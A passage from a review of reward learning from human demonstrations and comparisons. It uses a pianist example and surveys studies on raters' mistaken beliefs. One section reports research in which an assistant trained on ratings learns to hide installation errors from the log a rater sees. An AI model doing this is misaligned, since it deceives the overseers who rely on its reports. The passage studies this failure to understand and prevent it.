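The method depends on the stated limits. If the designer had said the first pianist fell at most 2 units short, the learner would have concluded that u was at most 6.67, which is wrong if the true value is 10. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance.

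Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to learn how good each person is without such limits. They assume that everyone's actions come from the same two policies, one good and one poor, in proportions that vary from person to person. They train a classifier to predict who took each action. If Anna usually acts well and Ben usually acts badly, an action typical of Anna is probably good.

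But the records would look the same if Anna were the one who usually acted badly. The method may therefore reverse good and bad, so an expert checks a few actions. One check worked about as well as five. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner poses the same problem.

In one test, six simulated demonstrators controlled a four-legged robot and took good actions only 5 to 15% of the time. Pan and colleagues' method scored 5,932, compared with 1,377 for the method that assumes random mistakes. But their method could also practise in the simulator, and they built the demonstrations from exactly two policies, as their method assumes.

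### Skill that varies with the situation

A person may choose reliably in familiar situations and erratically in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives each state its own precision, which multiplies the reward there. If we double the precision in a state and halve the reward, the predicted behaviour stays the same, so one person's demonstrations can't separate the two. Lerner proposes studying several people who share a goal but have different strengths, and has only preliminary simulation results.

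People may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others, which Kim and colleagues model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight*. They used data from 52 people who guided a pedestrian through traffic and 47 who drove in a highway game. For each group, they inferred one shared reward and several policies that planned over different distances, then estimated which policies people were using in each situation. This method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrian moves and 71.8% of the driving moves, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard IRL. The inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement came from a better model of how people planned.

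### The capable pianist who always plays the easy piece

A more consistent version of the doubtful pianist values success at 10 and would succeed 90% of the time, but thinks her chance is only 30%. Her temperature is 0.2, so she plays the easy piece at more than 99% of her recitals.

Suppose a learner knows her true chance and assumes that she does too. It considers two values for success and two levels of skill, all four combinations equally likely at first. After ten recitals in which she plays only the easy piece, it reaches these conclusions:

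| Possible explanation | Chance of choosing the easy piece each time | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (temperature 0.2), success worth 2 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Novice (temperature 5), success worth 2 | 61% | 0.7% |
| Novice, success worth 10 | 27% | less than 0.001% |
| Expert, success worth 10 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The learner estimates her skill correctly but firmly rejects the true explanation of her choices. Her consistency makes it more confident in the wrong explanation, whereas a noisier person's choices would leave some doubt.

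Knowing what she wants doesn't solve the problem if the learner still assumes that her beliefs are accurate. Suppose it knows that success is worth 10 to her. At any temperature, it will then expect her to play the hard piece at least half the time. The closest it can get to her real behaviour is choosing at random, so it will rate her as a complete novice. It would rate her as an expert from the same choices if it had to guess her goal.

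The methods differ in whether they can describe her at all:

| Method | Can it represent her? |
|---|---|
| One temperature for each person (Carreno-Medrano and colleagues) | No. It assumes that she and the robot agree about what her actions will lead to. |
| Random mistakes (Beliaev and colleagues) | No. If the hard piece is the best choice, random mistakes can't make her avoid it every time. |
| A reward bias for each person (Beliaev and Pedarsani) | It can reproduce her choices, but treats her doubt as a distorted view of what success is worth. |
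| A good and a poor policy (Pan and colleagues) | It can reproduce her choices if always playing the easy piece is the poor policy. An expert has to identify it as poor. |
| Ranked demonstrations (T-REX) | It doesn't model her, but can learn the right reward if someone who knows what she wants ranks a successful hard piece above an easy one. |
| Feasible reward sets (Kim and colleagues) | Yes, if the designer allows her to fall at least 5 units short. Her own choices then show only that success is worth at most 10. |

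None of these methods separately represents how likely she thinks she is to succeed. A model with a fixed reward bias, for example, would predict the same choices even after a teacher convinced her that she could play the hard piece.

The observer could infer the original doubtful pianist's confidence from her response to a prize for success only because it knew her temperature. A learner that doesn't know her temperature could compare the effect of the prize with that of an equal fee paid to her for attempting the hard piece. A higher temperature would shrink both effects by the same factor, so the prize always raises her log-odds of choosing the hard piece 0.3 times as much as the fee does. That ratio is her believed chance of success.

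Small payments may have no visible effect on the consistent pianist, but the learner can look for the amounts at which she begins to prefer the hard piece. She switches at a fee of 1 or a prize of 3.33, and 1 / 3.33 is again 0.3. The fee has to be 1 because the hard piece is worth 3 to her and the easy one is worth 4. Success must therefore be worth 3 / 0.3 = 10 to her. An equally consistent pianist who was 80% sure of success and valued it at 3.75 would also switch at a fee of 1, but would need a prize of only 1.25.

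## Do comparisons between outcomes avoid the problem?

Small payments can reveal how confident a pianist is, but few learning systems can pay the people they learn from. Many, including most language models, learn instead from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers or video clips, a program estimates the reward that best explains their choices, and the system trains on that reward.

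Comparing outcomes seems to remove the rater's ability from the inference, because the rater only has to judge. Suppose a program plays recordings of two successful performances, one of the easy piece and one of the hard piece, to the doubtful pianist and the lukewarm one. They choose as they would if their own success were certain, so the doubtful pianist nearly always picks the hard piece, while the lukewarm one leans towards the easy piece. Their confidence doesn't matter because both recorded performances have already succeeded.

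Now suppose the recording of the hard piece stops after the first page. Each pianist has to imagine the rest, and if she imagines herself playing it, the opening is worth 3 to her. Both then pick the hard piece 27% of the time, so the program can't distinguish them.

### Three ways to score an unfinished clip

Marklund and Van Roy studied comparisons of this kind in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). A partial trajectory is a limited stretch of behaviour, such as a clip. They compare three scores that a person might give it:

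- partial return = sum of r(s, a) over the clip
- cumulative advantage = sum of [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] over the clip
- bootstrapped return = sum of r(s, a) over the clip + V(final state)

Partial return counts only what happens in the clip. Cumulative advantage measures how far each action's value, Q*, falls short of the situation's value, V*, which is the value of the best action available. Both values assume that everything afterwards goes as well as possible. Bootstrapped return adds the person's own, possibly mistaken, estimate V of what will follow the clip. In each case, the softmax rule turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that the person chooses one over the other.

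Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot looking for treasure. Suppose the robot stands on the second of seven squares in a row, and the treasure is on the seventh. The treasure is worth 10 points, and each step subtracts 1 point. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. One viewer thinks the left edge is a dead end, while another thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure.

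| | Clip A | Clip B | How often the viewer picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting the robot to reappear | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 95% |

Both viewers want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but they make opposite choices because they have different beliefs about what happens next. Cumulative advantage predicts the same choices here if we calculate it from each viewer's beliefs. The problem arises when a learner's model correctly treats the left edge as a dead end and the learner is designed as if the second viewer shared that model. Her choice then fits only if she likes something about the left edge, so the learner may send the robot to push against the wall.

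### When goals and beliefs come apart

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can avoid this mistake by treating V as another unknown. If two clips end on the same square, the viewer expects the same future after both, so V cancels out. Suppose both end on the fourth square, but one takes two steps and the other takes four. Their scores differ by 2 whatever she believes, so the learner can infer, separately from her beliefs, that she counts each step as −1. It can then use her preference for clip A over clip B to infer her mistaken belief that the first square is worth 2 more than the fourth, when it is really worth 3 less.

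The same method works for the pianists. Complete recordings show how much each pianist values success. Unfinished ones then show how likely she thinks success is, provided that failure is worth nothing to her.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, if a reward and some V together fit a person's preferences between all possible clips, then that reward ranks long-run outcomes as she does. The first axiom is that some reward function expresses what she wants in the long run. The second is that she judges a clip using fixed beliefs about what would follow it, and that under these beliefs the clip has only a temporary effect on the future. A clip that ended with a permanent hand injury would break the second axiom. So would a clip that changed the viewer's beliefs, for example if the doubtful pianist became more confident after hearing herself succeed.

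They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when the two clips in each pair ended in the same place.

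The next table shows when each assumption leads to a reward that matches what the person wants, given unlimited data:

| How the person really compares clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
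| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is therefore the safest assumption of the three, but it doesn't help when a person judges decisions using false beliefs about the world. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may still require weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrations. A clip shows results as well as actions, so the viewer can see whether her goals are being met.

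### Mistaking means for ends

The usual RLHF method assumes that people judge by partial return. If they judge by bootstrapped return instead, the method will count expected future reward as part of the present reward. From unfinished recordings, it would infer that starting the hard piece is worth 3 in itself to the doubtful pianist, and so mistake her for the woman who enjoys the attempt and doesn't care about success.

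Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this can be disastrous even when the person's beliefs are correct. Suppose a day of rehearsal has a value of −1, the concert that follows has a value of 20, and the musicians must then rest for 98 days. Rehearsing and performing yields 19 every 100 days. If a learner wrongly values rehearsal at 1, it will expect 1 a day from rehearsing forever and 0.21 a day from giving concerts. It will therefore rehearse every day and never perform, which is the worst possible result.

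Their theorem covers only a simple model with this structure and three situations. They expect similar failures wherever the real goal can rarely be reached but an unpleasant step towards it can be repeated at will.

### What people do when they compare

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people judge clips by regret, which is cumulative advantage with the sign reversed. In one of its examples, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because nothing bad has happened to it so far, whereas regret favours the second.

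They tested this with a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains or loses a little on other squares. Participants learned the rules, played the game, and then compared pairs of short routes. Across 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, the regret model assigned a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The regret model also produced good rewards from fewer comparisons, though both models did well with enough data.

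The advantage is real but small. The experiment can't show which model suits people with false beliefs, because the researchers taught everyone how the game worked. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues say this will be less true of people with less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy tested only simulated people, so there is little direct evidence on whether real people with mistaken beliefs follow bootstrapped return.

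However, comparing decisions can show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. If she always picks the recording she prefers, comparing outcomes reveals only the order of her preferences. She would rank a successful hard piece above the easy one, and the easy one above a failure, whether success was worth 5 or 10 to her. But a machine that succeeds 60% of the time should attempt the hard piece only if success is worth 10, which makes the attempt worth 6 on average instead of 3. Her answer to whether the machine was right to attempt it will distinguish the two cases, but only if she knows the machine's chance of success, so the comparison again depends on her beliefs.

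How researchers ask also affects which kind of judgement they get. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) moved people's answers towards partial return or regret by showing them each clip's score on that measure or by training them to calculate it. Changing only the question had weaker and less consistent effects. When people trained in one game judged clips from another, only the partial return training carried over, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out.

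Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that these distinctions mostly disappear for language models, since raters usually compare single answers to a prompt. But an answer's value often depends on what happens later, such as whether the code runs or the advice works, which raters still have to guess.

### Doubts about the machine's ability

When people judge a machine's behaviour, their judgement often depends on what they believe the machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, and one who expects mistakes will prefer the long one, even though both want it to arrive quickly and safely.

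In their experiment, some participants first watched a self-driving car obey the rules, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. All then compared pairs of clips in which a car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen the car obey the rules (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers also excluded more than 100 of the 259 participants, mostly after quality checks, and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence.

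Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge by what the machine will really be able to do after training, rather than leave beliefs about its abilities out of their ratings altogether. In their simulations, a machine that always moved as intended scored 7.92 when the rater knew this, and 3.47 when the rater thought half of its moves would be random. When half of its moves really were random, a rater who thought it was perfect taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results. The researchers suggest showing raters typical examples of what the machine does now.

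### Seeing only part of what happened

Raters may also be wrong about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log, from which the assistant can hide error messages. Suppose the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failed one at −5, and a failed one with hidden errors at −6. If the log doesn't mention the installation, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, she will value what she sees at −0.6. Hiding a failure gets a better rating than leaving the errors in the log, so training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide failures.

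Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when a rater is too suspicious of silence. The assistant then wastes effort proving it did its work, for example by filling the log with detail she doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and training on her ratings produces behaviour that isn't really the best, that behaviour must involve at least one of these problems.

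A learner that knows what the rater believes can do better. In four small tests, taking her beliefs into account led to the best behaviour three times, while ignoring them never did. But the learner still can't determine some of her values. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so her ratings reveal only an average of what the two cases are worth to her. Without such ambiguity, small errors in the learner's model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the values it infers.

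### Favouring what one can follow

A rater who sees everything may still be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré (2025) treat this as a separate problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their example is someone who reads an entire mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

Suppose a reader values correctness at 10 and clarity at 3. She thinks a clearly written proof is 90% likely to be correct and a terse one 50% likely, so she values them at 12 and 5. In fact, the clear proof is wrong and the terse one is right. A learner that knows this, and assumes she does too, will conclude that she values clarity 7 points more than correctness. Her competence as a judge distorts the inference just as the pianist's confidence in her playing did.

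Lang and Forré propose treating her rating as a rating of what she believes she is looking at. If she compares two proofs that she thinks are equally likely to be correct, one clear and one terse, the learner can work out that clarity is worth 3 to her. Her preference for the clear proof in the first pair then gives 0.4 × correctness + 3 = 7, so correctness is worth 10. The learner must know her beliefs, and those beliefs must vary enough between examples. Lang and Forré suggest that AI models might describe raters' beliefs well enough, but their work is theoretical.

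There is evidence that limited competence misleads raters. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with little time or expertise to overrate answers and programs. The study doesn't directly show that people favour work because they can follow it. Expertise may not solve the problem. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rating emotional-support replies agreed well on how soothing a reply was (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on how endorsing it was (0.40).

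### What people ask an assistant to do

People's requests to AI assistants also reveal preferences, but these requests depend on what people believe about their own ability and the assistant's. Suppose a correct report is worth 10 to an analyst. She thinks she has a 60% chance of getting it right herself, so doing it herself is worth 6 minus 3 for the effort, or 3. She thinks the assistant has only a 30% chance, so asking is worth 3 minus 0.5 for the effort of asking and checking, or 2.5. She therefore does the work herself. If the assistant would really succeed 90% of the time, asking would be worth 8.5. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she enjoys writing reports enough to give up at least 5.5.

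Recent studies suggest that such beliefs matter. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in controlled simulations that beliefs about an AI's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether users delegated a task to it. It warns that poor early experiences may stop people delegating even the tasks a model does well. In interviews for *Beyond Tools* (2025), heavy users of language models described the output as general and uniform, and looked for other approaches to creative work. Someone who saw only their requests might think these users had no creative work to do.

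People's beliefs about themselves seem to matter too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) cites a 2023 study by He and colleagues that found that people who overestimate their own competence rely on AI less appropriately. The 2026 paper's main finding is that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, so satisfaction ratings may not correct the impression that requests give of what people want.

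Most of this evidence concerns delegation, trust and ratings, and little of it shows how beliefs change what people ask for. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) comes close. It reports an experiment in which 2,059 people wrote instructions for stronger or weaker image generators, but they didn't know which one they had, so the experiment varied what the system could do and not what people had been led to expect. No published study seems to have tested the question directly by asking people how likely they and the assistant are to succeed, changing one of those beliefs, and seeing what they then ask for.

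### Wanting help without knowing why

Users may not know when they want an assistant's help, even if it asks them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Across 750 comparisons, effort was the best predictor of wanting help (a correlation of 0.60), while urgency had almost no effect. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first on average.

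A rule based on these rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule weighting all four factors equally and 61.3% for one based on people's behaviour. The gap is modest, and the behavioural rule had an advantage because its weights came from choices in the same study. Participants ranked effort almost as highly as urgency (average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06, where 1 is the most important), so Lai and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences.

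The study also doesn't show whether people want help with a demanding email because writing it is tedious or because they expect to write it badly. The researchers didn't ask participants how well they thought they could write each email. Participants' beliefs about the assistant may also have affected where they wanted help. Some trusted it more with emails that followed a template, and a few said they wanted help where they could easily check the draft.

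These results cast doubt on people's explanations of their choices, but they don't show that people misstate their chances of success. An assistant that wants to know why someone hasn't asked for help with a report could therefore ask them to estimate their own chance of getting it right and the assistant's, instead of asking for their reasons.
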